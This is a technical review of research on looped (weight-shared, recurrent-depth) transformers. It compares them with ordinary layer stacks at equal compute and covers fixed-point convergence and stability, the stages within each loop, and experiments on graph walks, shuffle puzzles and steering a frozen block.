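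To test how well models use what they learn, one experiment had them learn the rules of arithmetic modulo 23 from examples and evaluate nested expressions. On expressions with 24 operations, a model with three layers run once got 11.0% right, one with twelve different layers got 34.8%, and one with three layers looped four times got 92.2%.

The twelve-layer model had enough depth and weights to copy the looped solution, but it didn't learn one as good within the training budget. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights leaves fewer possible solutions to search during training.

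Another experiment used the invented facts from Yao and colleagues' multi-hop work. On three-hop questions, models with more loops learned faster and needed fewer distinct training questions. Looping may also help because a fact stored in a layer that runs too early becomes available again on the next pass. The accuracy results don't show which mechanism is responsible, and both may contribute.

### Ordinary models at equal compute

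In most of the newest comparisons, stacking different layers gives lower loss than repeating the same ones. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, November 2026) reports a "depth ladder" of models with 46 to 110 million parameters, all trained on the same 2 billion tokens. In the looped versions, each layer runs twice before the next one starts.

| Layer executions | Different layers | Half as many layers, each run twice | Difference |
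|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.951 nats | 3.055 nats | 0.104 |
| 12 | 2.818 nats | 2.919 nats | 0.101 |

The ordinary models performed better by about 0.10 nats at equal compute. Looping helped compared with running the same layers once, but it recovered only 35% of the gain from doubling three layers to six and 24% of that from doubling six to twelve.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the exchange rate between loops and layers over 116 training runs. Every model had 20 virtual layers. Two at each end ran once, and the 16 between them were either all different or a smaller block looped two, four or eight times. They fitted the losses with an effective number of parameters,

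*N*_effective = *N*_once + *r*^φ · *N*_looped,

where *r* is the number of loops. If φ were 1, looping a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, the extra loops would be worthless. The best fit was φ = 0.46. A four-layer block looped four times is then worth about 4 × 4^0.46 ≈ 7.6 different layers, though it costs as much to run as 16.

At equal compute, the looped models trailed by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two loops and by 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. In the one test beyond the main series, which used about 20 times its largest compute budget, a model with four loops still trailed by 0.061 nats.

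In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a different formula to nearly 600 runs. By that formula, two loops are worth about 1.9 copies of the block, and no number of loops is worth more than about three. Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent gives 1.4 copies for two loops. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) also finds a finite limit on the value of looping.

The two formulas give different values for a loop, but both predict that unlooped models do better at equal compute. The disadvantage of looping can be small. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, a 344-million-parameter model looped twice had a slightly lower loss than a 471-million-parameter unlooped model (2.36 nats against 2.37), but used 8% more training compute.

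*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception, in which a looped model with 20 billion parameters overtook an ordinary one with 30 billion after about 600 billion training tokens. The models are mixtures of experts, in which the feed-forward part of each layer consists of many separate networks (the experts) and each token uses only a few.

Gao and colleagues call the two models compute-matched, but they matched the time per training step rather than the amount of arithmetic. Storing fewer layers freed memory, which let the hardware run more efficiently, and they used the time saved to make the looped model larger. Its layers performed 1.42 times as much arithmetic as the other model's, by their estimate. The result is useful to anyone who pays for chips by the hour, but it doesn't show that repeating a layer helps as much as adding a new one.

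Reasoning tests provide a stronger exception. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and averaged its scores on seven maths and coding tests. Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the unlooped model's average from 43.2 to 49.5, but a looped version trained on the original data scored even higher. Loss on general text depends heavily on memorised knowledge, so a model with worse loss can still do better on problems where knowledge matters less.

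### Looping only the middle

Many designs keep some layers separate and share the rest. Saunshi and colleagues kept separate layers at both ends and looped only the middle, using 12 layers' worth of weights in total. The closed-book score rose from 9.3 to 11.0, almost matching the 24-layer model's 11.2, but the maths score fell from 34.3 to 28.3.

In *Encode, Think, Decode*, Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025) chose which layers to loop by measuring how much each one changed the direction of the residual stream. In the 16-layer OLMo 2 1B, the direction changed more slowly after the seventh layer and faster again over the last five, so they looped the four layers in between. They then reran the final phase of the model's training, on 50 billion tokens, with those layers looped.

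With five loops, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 44.1% to 56.6%, while the average on two tests of factual recall rose only from 37.6% to 38.2%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 4.6% to 6.2% with three loops but fell to 3.7% with four.

The baseline in these figures ran only 16 layers per token, against 32 for the model with five loops, so the gains include the benefit of extra compute. Comparisons between looped designs are fairer:

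| Design | Virtual layers | Average on the two maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 layers looped twice | 32 | 25.0% |
| Chosen 4 layers looped five times | 32 | 30.5% |
| Middle 12 layers looped twice | 28 | 29.3% |
| Chosen 4 layers looped four times | 28 | 29.6% |

Koishekenov and colleagues tried looping different blocks of layers. Maths scores were highest with their original choice of block, and reading comprehension scores were highest with an earlier one. For maths, keeping the first and last layers out of the loop mattered much more than finding the best four layers to loop. The difference between the two tasks suggests that the layers have different roles. But some blocks may work better when repeated because their output is in a format they can also take as input.

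The order of repetition also matters. If a model loops its whole 48-layer stack, its third layer runs again as virtual layer 51, where it receives a far more processed state. Gao and colleagues argue that one set of weights may then have to serve two different roles, and they instead run each layer twice in a row. In their tests, this order did worse at first but better after about 1.2 trillion tokens. This result would be expected if layers at different depths have distinct roles, though Gao and colleagues did not test whether conflicting roles caused the difference.

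### Layers that start out the same

Another approach is to start with copied layers and let them diverge. A depth-grown model starts shallow, and researchers duplicate layers in the middle at intervals during training. The copies have their own weights from then on, so the finished model is an ordinary transformer with as much capacity to store facts as any other of its size.

In Kapl and colleagues' tests, the better of two growing methods used roughly 80% of the usual training compute. At 1.7 billion parameters, it matched the standard model's loss of 1.96 nats and scored slightly higher on closed-book tests. It raised accuracy from 34.6% to 48.0% on the reasoning primitives and from 13.6% to 18.2% on maths word problems.

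The grown layers remained similar enough to be repeated. Running a middle block of four layers again after training, with no further preparation, as much as doubled accuracy on a word-copying task, while a standard model rarely benefited from the same repetition.

Kapl and colleagues also found that swapping layers harmed a four-layer block looped six times much more than it harmed a standard model, so the layers inside that block seem to do different jobs even though every loop repeats them. Swaps harmed a looped model with separate layers at both ends about as much as the standard one, so not all looped models are this sensitive.

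Saunshi and colleagues reached a similar compromise with a training penalty that pulled the weights of successive four-layer blocks towards the same direction. The blocks ended with cosine similarities of about 0.98 or more. Loss stayed the same, but the maths score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and the primitives score from 47.5 to 57.2. Two sets of weights with a cosine similarity of 0.98 can still differ by a fifth of their length, which is evidently enough freedom to preserve the loss.

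### Small changes to shared weights

A model can also share most of its weights and give each loop a small correction. Jaggi (2026), in *Tying the Loop*, describes one such design, Relaxed Recursive Transformers, which recovers most of the performance of the full-size models it starts from. On loop *t*, a shared matrix *W* becomes

*W* + *B*ₜ*A*ₜ,

where *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ are narrow matrices. A separate 2,048 × 2,048 matrix for every loop would need about 4.2 million numbers each time. A correction of width 8 needs only 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768.

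Jaggi's own experiments tested which parts of a layer benefit most from separate weights. In 32-layer mixture-of-experts models that already shared their experts, giving each layer its own attention lowered the loss by 0.03 to 0.06 nats. Giving each layer its own router, the component that picks the experts, changed the loss by less than 0.01 nats. Leaving the first two and last two layers out of the sharing lowered it by about 0.10 nats. Layers may therefore differ more in which information they attend to than in how they process it.

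In a larger model, sharing experts within groups of four layers cut the parameters from 7.12 billion to 3.50 billion and raised the loss only slightly, from 2.820 to 2.825 nats. But training lasted only 15.7 billion tokens, about two per parameter of the full model. That may be too little text for the full model to use its extra parameters, so longer training could widen the gap.

### What equal scores can show

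A looped model can fall behind a stack of the same depth even if the stack's layers don't have distinct roles. Two layers can perform the same operation, such as looking up a fact about a person, while storing different facts. Forcing them to share weights would reduce how many facts the model can store without removing any stage of its reasoning. The 0.10-nat deficit could come entirely from this lost storage.

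If the looped model performs as well as the stacked one, the task doesn't need different weights at different depths. Each pass might still do something different, because it receives a different state, and the steered graph walks showed that a frozen block can perform several operations.

Two of Kolokolov's six-layer models show that loss is a poor measure of how much a model relies on its loop. In both, learned gates between 0 and 1 scaled what each extra pass added. One model always trained with two passes, and its gates came close to 1 in the later layers. The other trained with one to six passes, and its gates settled between about 0.1 and 0.5. Their best losses were nearly identical, at 2.919 and 2.916 nats. But when Kolokolov ran each layer only once, the first model's loss rose to 4.96 nats, while the second's rose only to 3.00.

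## What changes from one loop to the next

When every loop uses the same weights, two loops can differ only if they receive different states. If a loop returns exactly the state it received, every later loop will return that state too. Such a state is called a fixed point, and a model that reaches one early gains nothing from its remaining loops. It therefore matters whether and when trained models reach a fixed point, and what their loops do before then.

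### A cycle inside a fixed point

The layers of a settled block can still be busy. Take the earlier recurrence, which halves a number and adds 1, and treat it as a block of two layers:

| Loop | After "halve" | After "add 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.875 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 |

In the limit, the first layer changes the state from 2 to 1, and the second changes it back to 2. Each layer has its own fixed point and still changes the state by 1 in every loop, but the two changes cancel.

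Blayney and colleagues prove that if a looped block of any length has a fixed point, so does the sequence that starts at each later layer and wraps around. Suppose that running layers 1 to *k* on a state *X* returns *X*, and let *Y* be the state after layer 1. Running layers 2 to *k* on *Y* gives *X*, and running layer 1 again gives *Y*. So *Y* is a fixed point of the sequence that starts at layer 2, and the same argument applies to every later layer. These fixed points can all be different, in which case the state traces a repeating cycle.

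Blayney and colleagues' proof that attention settles along with the states also bounds how much it can change per loop. Using the best known constant for softmax, the bound becomes

change in attention ≤ (*B*κ / √*d*) · change in the layer's input,

where both changes are from one loop to the next. *B* is the largest size the inputs reach, κ is the size of the weights that score pairs of tokens, and *d* is the width of the attention head. Since each layer has its own input, each can settle on its own pattern. One layer might spread its attention widely in every loop while another always looks at a single token.

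### Three models settle and one drifts

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models on 256 maths problems from GSM8K and measured how far each layer's state was from its own state in loop 128. This distance is zero at loop 128 even in a model that never settles, so the useful information is how early it falls. It fell quickly in three of the models, while Ouro's state kept changing.

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Loops in training | Settles? | Pattern of attention within a loop |
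|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | Like Llama models |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | Yes | Unlike any known ordinary model |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 on average | Yes | Repeats the middle of the original Llama |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | Yes | Like a Parcae model trained with one loop |

Geiping and colleagues noticed that the states of some tokens in Huginn behave differently from the rest, circling indefinitely or moving steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues later found this in only about 0.02% of tokens. A long system prompt describing Huginn's personality raised the figure to 0.14%, compared with 0.05% for meaningless padding of the same length. These percentages are rough because Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by eye, but such tokens remained rare under other settings.

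In all four models, including Ouro, each layer's attention over the first eight loops was most similar to its own attention in other loops. A model that solves the eight-node puzzle one hop per loop has to attend to a new arrow each time. Most attention heads therefore do not seem to be moving through these maths problems one step per loop, although a few could be, because the comparison averages over all heads. The prompts also included the written solutions, so the models had little need to work through several steps silently.

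### Stages within each loop

To see whether layers specialise, Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each one spreads its attention. The token at position *i* can attend to *i* tokens, counting itself. If α*ᵢⱼ* is the weight it gives to token *j*, its mixing score is

(−Σⱼ α*ᵢⱼ* log α*ᵢⱼ*) / log *i*,

which they average over tokens. The score is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and 1 when the weight is spread evenly. A token that divides its attention equally between two of eight visible tokens scores log 2 / log 8, or one third.

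The score rises and falls from layer to layer within a loop, and the next loop repeats the same pattern. An ordinary model goes through its stages once, from mixing tokens to refining a prediction, while Ouro and Parcae go through a similar sequence in every loop. The retrofitted Llama began as an ordinary model. Its unlooped layers at each end keep the first and last stages, and its loop repeats the middle ones.

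Huginn's profile is the exception. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its design, which rescales the residual stream at every layer and so suppresses the very long first-token vector behind the stages of ordinary models. When they removed the feed-forward contribution that produces this vector, the stages also departed from the ordinary pattern.

Other measurements confirm that layers within a loop differ. On multiple-choice science questions, linear probes were generally most accurate in the middle of the block, while the logit lens was most accurate near the end of the block. Ouro has no separate output layers, so each loop ends with something close to a prediction. In later loops, logit-lens accuracy drops over the early layers and then recovers, as if those layers were turning a nearly finished answer back into a form the block can process.

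Ouro's training may encourage this cycle. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Looped Transformers*, that it scores the predictions from every loop, so each loop has to end with a usable answer. Scoring every loop isn't essential, though, since Blayney and colleagues also report evidence of self-organised stages in small models that ran four loops and were scored only on the last.

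These findings support the view that a loop contains distinct stages and that later loops repeat them. The evidence for distinct stages comes mostly from reading states. Kapl and colleagues add causal evidence, because swapping layers was especially harmful inside a looped four-layer block. Each layer keeps a similar role from one loop to the next, but the evidence doesn't show that every repetition is useful.

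### What improves between loops

In Huginn, probe accuracy on the science questions rose steeply for about ten loops and then levelled off, so the early loops were improving the state.

Lu and colleagues looked for a more specific kind of progress, a chain of thought that could be read from successive loops. They gave Huginn sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, had it answer immediately, and ran 16 loops. If Huginn worked step by step, 6 should come up before 7. They tracked 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and in which the intermediate result and final answer were both single digits. Both numbers climbed quickly in the early loops, with the final answer generally ahead. Around loop 6, the intermediate result overtook the final answer in most examples. Lu and colleagues do not explain why.

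This is only weak evidence against step-by-step work. Huginn got 19% of such sums right, so the 67 successes may include answers it had memorised or guessed. Its four looped layers might also do both operations within one loop, leaving no delay between loops to detect. Lu and colleagues accept that a subtler chain could exist.

Extra loops improved Huginn's accuracy up to a point, but they did not replace written reasoning. Under strict scoring, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256 when it wrote no steps. It solved 24.9% when it wrote out its reasoning.

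The sizes and directions of the changes also suggest that looping refines the state. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model of GPT-2's size with three looped groups: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within each group, the change made by each loop shrank rapidly over 5 to 10 loops. Moving from one group to the next changed the state more, so the coarse changes came from using different layers and the finer ones from repeating them.

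Successive changes within a group had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.65, or an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. Each step turned but still pointed partly the same way as the one before, so the state curved towards its end point. Pappone and colleagues call the steps increasingly orthogonal, but orthogonal steps would have a cosine of 0. Their model was small and trained on only 300 million tokens, and they did not alter any states to test what the steps do.

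Because the path curves, steps can stay the same size while their direction keeps changing, so a rule based on size alone may stop the loop at the wrong time. Pappone and colleagues instead stop when the difference between consecutive steps has been small twice in a row. Loosening this rule's threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality.

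### What keeps a loop stable

Blayney and colleagues explain part of the difference between models with an equation from the Parcae work:

*x*(*t*+1) = *A* · *x*(*t*) + *B* · *e* + *R*.

Here *A* determines how the old state carries over, *B* determines how the original input *e* enters, and *R* is the nonlinear contribution of attention and the feed-forward layers. If we ignore *R*, the state converges only if the spectral radius ρ of *A*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is less than 1. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks the directions it doesn't rotate.

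If the state is a single number and the input is 1, the rule becomes *h*(*t*+1) = ρ*h*(*t*) + 1. Each loop multiplies any error by ρ. Starting from 0, the state approaches 1.33 if ρ is 0.25, 2 if ρ is 0.5, and 4 if ρ is 0.75. If ρ is 1, the state grows by 1 in every loop.

Re-injecting the input in each loop keeps the question from fading out of the model's state. Without the "+ 1", a state with ρ = 0.5 would shrink to less than 0.1% of its starting size in ten loops. Huginn, the retrofitted models and Parcae re-inject the input, but Ouro doesn't. In a model without re-injection, the residual stream carries the old state over unchanged, so ρ is exactly 1.

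Re-injection usually passes the old state and the input through a new matrix. In a wide model, a standard random initialization of this matrix gives a ρ of about 0.82. After training, Blayney and colleagues measured 0.24 in Huginn and between 0.45 and 0.52 in three retrofitted models. The linear analysis does not strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both rescale the residual stream.

In untrained 12-layer models, most ways of rescaling the vectors were stable with re-injection of the input, and all of them were unstable without it. Ouro's arrangement was unstable even with re-injection, so re-injection might not be enough to stop Ouro's drift.

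Mathematical guarantees of convergence can also be much stricter than necessary. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) tests a loop with eight numbers and a nonlinear part of adjustable strength. The standard guarantee covers strengths below 0.117, but the loop settled at strengths up to 0.25 and did not settle at 0.30. The guarantee is stricter than necessary because it assumes that the nonlinear function is as steep as possible everywhere, while the function was flatter near the fixed point.

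Some loops circle a fixed point without reaching it. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, correct this by moving only part of the way to each new state:

next state = η · (loop's output) + (1 − η) · (old state).

Suppose a loop multiplies errors by −1.2, so an error of 1 becomes −1.2 and then 1.44. Taking partial steps with η = 0.5 changes the factor to 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 = −0.1, and the error quickly disappears. The fixed point does not move, because the output and the old state are equal there. Partial steps cannot stop errors from growing when the factor is +1.2, which would fall only to 1.1 with the same η.

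### More loops than in training

To isolate the effect of stability, Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number, ρ, replaced *A*. They set ρ to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. Training used a random number of loops, 8 on average and never more than 16. They then ran the trained models for up to 128 loops.

At ρ = 1.0, the residual stream kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. The mixing profile drifted away from the one at loop 16. At ρ = 0.25, the profile hardly changed and predictions stayed steady, though steady predictions show only that the extra loops did no harm. The comparison is good evidence that stability preserves the stages, since little else differed between the models.

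Comparisons between existing models are less clear because the models differ in more than stability. Ouro gets worse when it runs more loops than in training, while Huginn stays level or improves, but Ouro was trained with four loops and Huginn with a wide range of loop counts. Le and colleagues point out that an improvement at a high loop count is extrapolation only if the count exceeds those used in training.

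Puzzles provide a stronger example of useful extrapolation. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a model on very hard Sudokus, using at most 16 iterations. Running it for more than 1,000 iterations from several random starting states raised accuracy above 99%. An ordinary 64-layer model scored 2.6%. Accuracy was lower when the state was still changing by larger amounts, so convergence was a useful sign that the model had found the solution.

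Extra loops can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) attributes it partly to drift in late loops and corrects the size and direction of the updates. *Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) examines whether a harmful loop moves in an unhelpful direction or goes too far in a helpful one. If it goes too far, a shorter step in the same direction can recover the lost progress.

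### The dispute over fixed points

Huang, Shi and colleagues write in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (2026) that it "remains contested" whether looped language models should learn fixed points. Some developers use a small, fixed number of loops and ignore convergence, while others train models to converge and run them for many more loops.

A looped model whose state settles could use less memory when generating text. Each layer stores information about every token for later tokens to attend to, and a layer inside the loop normally stores a separate copy for each loop. If the state has settled, the copy from the last loop should be enough. With five loops, a model that has one layer before the loop, two in it and one after it would then store 4 copies per token instead of 12.

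Huang, Shi and colleagues tested this on models with 1.6 billion parameters. A model always trained with five loops solved 50.6% of GSM8K problems when it kept every copy, but 21.2% when it kept only the last. Another model, whose training varied the number of loops and learned which counts to favour, solved 47.9% with only the last copy. Varying the number of loops made the model work almost as well with one copy as the fixed-depth model did with all of them. Each result comes from a single training run.

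Training can also take less computation. In smaller experiments, Huang, Shi and colleagues computed weight updates through only the last two of five loops. When they then ran the model for 64 loops, its perplexity rose by at most 2%, compared with more than 25% for a model trained with updates through all five, so the truncated updates also made the states more stable. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) uses a numerical solver to find the fixed point directly. Its 770-million-parameter model outperformed an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text.

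Convergence can also serve as a stopping rule. Movahedi and colleagues' model loops until its state barely changes, so harder puzzles get more computation. Their changes to the architecture also help it track shuffles of five objects, a version of the cups problem. Without those changes, extra loops either failed to help the model handle longer sequences of shuffles or made its states grow out of control.

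The main argument against many loops is that each one takes computation that could instead go to more layers, wider layers or more training text. Gao and colleagues use only two loops for this reason. In their sweep of small models, each trained on 250 billion tokens, the second loop brought the largest benefit for the computation it used. They do not argue that settling is harmful, and they accept that more loops may be worthwhile when plenty of computation is available to run the model.

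Another objection is that the later loops are wasted if the states settle. Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, warn that repeated passes often converge to similar, "stagnant" states. They give each loop two extra inputs, its position in the sequence of loops and the size of the step it should take. With three layers looped eight times, these inputs lowered perplexity from 10.91 to 10.28, compared with 9.49 for 24 different layers. The loop's position alone lowered it to 10.38, so most of the improvement came from letting the block behave differently in different loops. This suggests that strict repetition hurts performance.

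Settling may also erase intermediate results. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) points out that a loop must shrink differences between states to be stable, which conflicts with the need to preserve a partial answer until a later step uses it. Re-injection restores the question in every loop, but not a result first computed in loop 2. That result will fade unless later loops rewrite it or some directions in the state shrink very slowly. Movahedi and colleagues also warn that too much shrinkage severely limits what a model can compute, so they let training adjust the amount.

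A model can also settle on a wrong answer. Huang, Geng and Kolter found stable states that decode to incorrect Sudoku solutions. More iterations don't help once a model has settled in such a state, but restarting from another random state may.

Sudoku suits fixed points unusually well because a finished grid breaks no rules and needs no further changes. A walk along arrows has no such stopping point. In the eight-node example, every node leads to another, so a loop that always takes one hop would reach the correct answer, 8, and then move on to 5. A model trained towards a fixed point must therefore also keep track of how many hops remain, so that it stays at 8.

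Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether stable behaviour helps or restricts reasoning. The evidence that settling reduces memory use and training cost is fairly direct, but the evidence that it improves reasoning comes mainly from puzzles with a recognisable finished state.

### Useful work before and after settling

The model makes all its progress on a token in the loops before the token's state settles, so similar behaviour in loops 50 and 100 is weak evidence of how the model solved the problem.

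Some tokens settle in fewer loops than others. Huang, Shi and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per loop. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with how long it took to settle. A single loop count for a whole text can therefore be too high for some tokens and too low for others. In the Sudoku model, easy cases settled within one to five iterations, while the hardest needed far more.

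Huang, Shi and colleagues also varied how many loops their 1.6-billion-parameter model used to read a GSM8K problem, but always used five to write the answer. Accuracy was 6.2% with one loop, 33.1% with two, 44.3% with three and 47.9% with five. The second loop added 27 percentage points, and the fourth and fifth together added less than 4. As with Geiping and colleagues' science scores, this levelling off fits either uniform depth or distinct stages.

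They then trained a small network without loops to predict the final state, and ran one ordinary loop after it. When this network processed the problem, accuracy was 32.9%, about the same as with two loops. A direct prediction could replace some of the repeated work, but it lost much of the benefit of all five loops.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's models come closer to making the loop unnecessary. During training, the unlooped layers learned to produce a first guess increasingly close to the fixed point, and by the end, removing the solver did little harm to performance. The loop had given the other layers a training target, so a loop can improve a model during training even if the finished model hardly needs it.

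## Whether one loop performs one step of the task

On ordinary text, nobody knows what a model's intermediate results should be, so it is hard to measure what a single loop achieves. Researchers therefore use graph walks and similar puzzles to study the loops that run before the state settles and to check whether each loop takes one hop.

### Walks at different speeds

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* studies seventeen small models, each with a two-layer block. Twelve ran the block for eight loops and five for six. The training questions required one to eight hops, and training scored only the answer after the last loop, so the models could reach it in any way. The researchers then gave each model eight-hop questions from every starting node of 512 new ten-node cycles and applied the output layer after each loop.

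| How the most common answer moved | Eight-loop models | Six-loop models |
|---|---|---|
| One node per loop | 5 | 0 |
| Two nodes per loop, then no further | 2 | 3 |
| Two nodes per loop, then one | 0 | 1 |
| Pauses, jumps, ties or mixed speeds | 5 | 1 |

One loop therefore does not always equal one hop, even when the model has enough loops to take one hop in each. An eight-loop model that moved one node in every loop would also overshoot the answer to a three-hop question by five nodes, so it had to stay on the same node during some loops.

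These readouts give the most common answer over 5,120 questions, which can hide differences between questions. One model's answer jumped seven nodes in a single loop, but its block may not have taken seven hops at once. The output layer may have been unable to read the earlier nodes, or the model may have built up longer pointers at other positions, as in pointer doubling.

*Inside the Loop* used linear probes on cycles of 16 nodes and found steadier progress. In a four-layer block looped eight times, the nodes of a four-hop walk became readable a few layers apart, and the answer was readable by the end of the fourth loop. Models with other numbers of loops moved through the walk at different rates. When the researchers replaced the state at the answer position with one from a walk with a different starting node, the answer changed accordingly, so the model was using these states.

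An ordinary stack of 32 different layers failed in all five training runs at the learning rate that suited the looped model. At a lower rate it succeeded in four, but no node after the start was readable in its first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. Sharing weights seems to favour gradual progress, but scoring the stack's predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24 also produced a series of readable hops, with uneven gaps between them.

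### How training sets the speed

The number of loops in training can determine how much each loop does. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped models on puzzles equivalent to the shuffled cups, in which the model gives the order of the cups after every shuffle. After each loop, they found the point up to which all the answers were right. This point moved forward at a nearly constant speed *v*, which closely matched the minimum that training required:

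*v* ≈ number of shuffles / number of loops.

| Loops in training for *n* shuffles of four cups | Shuffles needed per loop | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2*n* | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| *n* | 1 | 1.00 |
| *n*/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| *n*/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The models use two loops for each step of the task with the largest loop budget, and cover four steps in each loop with the smallest. Training led them to work through the sequence in order, although they could have combined neighbouring shuffles in pairs and finished in about log *n* loops.

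Zhang and colleagues checked that the moving point reflected real computation by replacing the state at one position after one loop. This harmed the answers only at later positions, where the model had not yet computed them. Retraining a finished model with a different number of loops also changed its speed. A model trained on a five-cup puzzle went from 1 shuffle per loop to 2, and models trained on the four-cup puzzle slowed from 2.4 to 1.2.

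The rule has exceptions. Models that tracked whether a string had an odd number of ones never went slower than about 1 to 1.5 bits per loop, however many loops they had. On the five-cup puzzle, models reached only about 2.5 steps per loop when training required 4. On the graph walks, two of the eight-loop models moved two nodes per loop when one would have been enough.

If a model is known to track *v* shuffles per loop, it should need about *n*/*v* loops for *n* shuffles, which suggests when to stop. Four-cup models trained with few loops were less accurate when stopped too early or too late. On 32 shuffles, they got 38% of the answers right after 4 loops, 97% after 16, and 78% after 48.

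Even looking up one fact can take several loops. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, trained models to memorise details about invented people and measured how well a trained decoder could predict each detail after every loop. In eight-loop models whose training scored only the final loop, the decoder reached 95% of its final performance after about 3.9 loops when the model knew 20,000 people and 6.7 when it knew 100,000. When training scored every loop, with a separate output adjustment for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight set-ups tested, so the delay came from the training method rather than from the lookup itself.

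### Steering a frozen block

The experiments so far show that models progress at different speeds, but not what makes a given loop take one hop or two. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* tests whether the state entering the loop can determine this. In its steering experiment, a frozen model runs six loops to reach the eight-hop answer, node *u*. A linear map then alters the state, and the block runs once more. The researchers trained one map until this extra loop gave the node after *u*, and a second until the loop gave the node two hops after *u*.

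On new graphs, the one-hop map raised accuracy from 48.2% to 99.6%, and the two-hop map succeeded 98.2% of the time. The unsteered score was already high, probably because this model still tended to move one node per loop when its six loops ended. The two-hop result is therefore more striking, since the map made the same weights go twice as far from the same starting state.

Control weakened quickly when the researchers applied a map before each of several extra loops:

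| Extra loops | One-hop map each time | Two-hop map each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 23.4% |
| 4 | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 10.6% |

Guessing among ten nodes would give 10% accuracy. Accuracy also depended on the order of the moves. It was 65.3% for a one-hop move followed by a two-hop move and 74.5% for the reverse, although both should end at the same node. The map evidently produces a state that differs from the one it was trained to alter, even when the current node is right.

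Training the maps for repeated use delayed the decline in accuracy but did not prevent it. In a separate set of eight-node models, maps trained through loop 16 were 97.4% accurate over loops 9 to 16 but only 35.1% accurate over loops 17 to 32. One accurate transition is therefore weak evidence that a model can repeat it indefinitely.

### Where the model looks and what it retrieves

Copying only an attention head's pattern from another run changes which positions the head attends to, while copying its output also transfers the information the head retrieved in that run.

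Suppose run 1 has reached node C, which leads to D in its graph. Run 2 has reached A, which leads to B, and in its graph C leads to E. If run 2 receives the attention pattern from run 1, it should follow C's arrow in its own graph and answer E. If it instead receives the head's output from run 1, it should answer D, even though its own graph has no arrow from C to D.

The experimenters made both changes in three graph models and in a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro. They had fine-tuned Ouro on sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", with questions about who holds the letter after a given number of steps.

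| Copied from run 1 | Predicted answer | Graph models | Ouro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Head output | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

The same method showed how steering works. Copying attention patterns from a steered run into an unsteered one raised the graph models' accuracy at taking one hop from 39.2% to 61.6%. In Ouro, copying the patterns of sixteen heads in the last loop raised the number of correct answers to eight-step questions from 0 to 248 out of 256. Full steering gave 251. Copying only the steered values, the content the heads retrieve, left the score at 0.

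Swapping attention patterns between one-hop and two-hop runs also changed how far the graph models moved. With patterns from a two-hop run, a one-hop run gave the two-hop answer 65.9% of the time, up from 0.1%. Using one-hop patterns in a two-hop run raised one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The state therefore determines how far the model moves largely by directing attention. The researchers chose these three graph models because they seemed to use both speeds without steering, so they are not a random sample.

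### Whether steering selects a move or adds one

The frozen block has to look up the arrows, but the linear map has 25,088 trainable parameters, so it could still supply part of a procedure the model never learned.

To test this, the experimenters trained five pairs of eight-loop models on eight-hop questions. The models in each pair began with the same weights and saw the same examples. Training scored one model only on its final answer and the other also on the correct node after every loop. Once frozen, the models had very different abilities:

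| Result of one more loop | Scored only at the end | Scored after every loop |
|---|---|---|
| Without a map | Stays at the answer | Moves one node |
| One-hop map | 66.5% | 100% |
| Two-hop map | 50.5% | 13.2% |

Both cases used the same kind of map, so the difference comes from what the models had learned. The results support selection over addition, though a different kind of map might have produced the missing moves.

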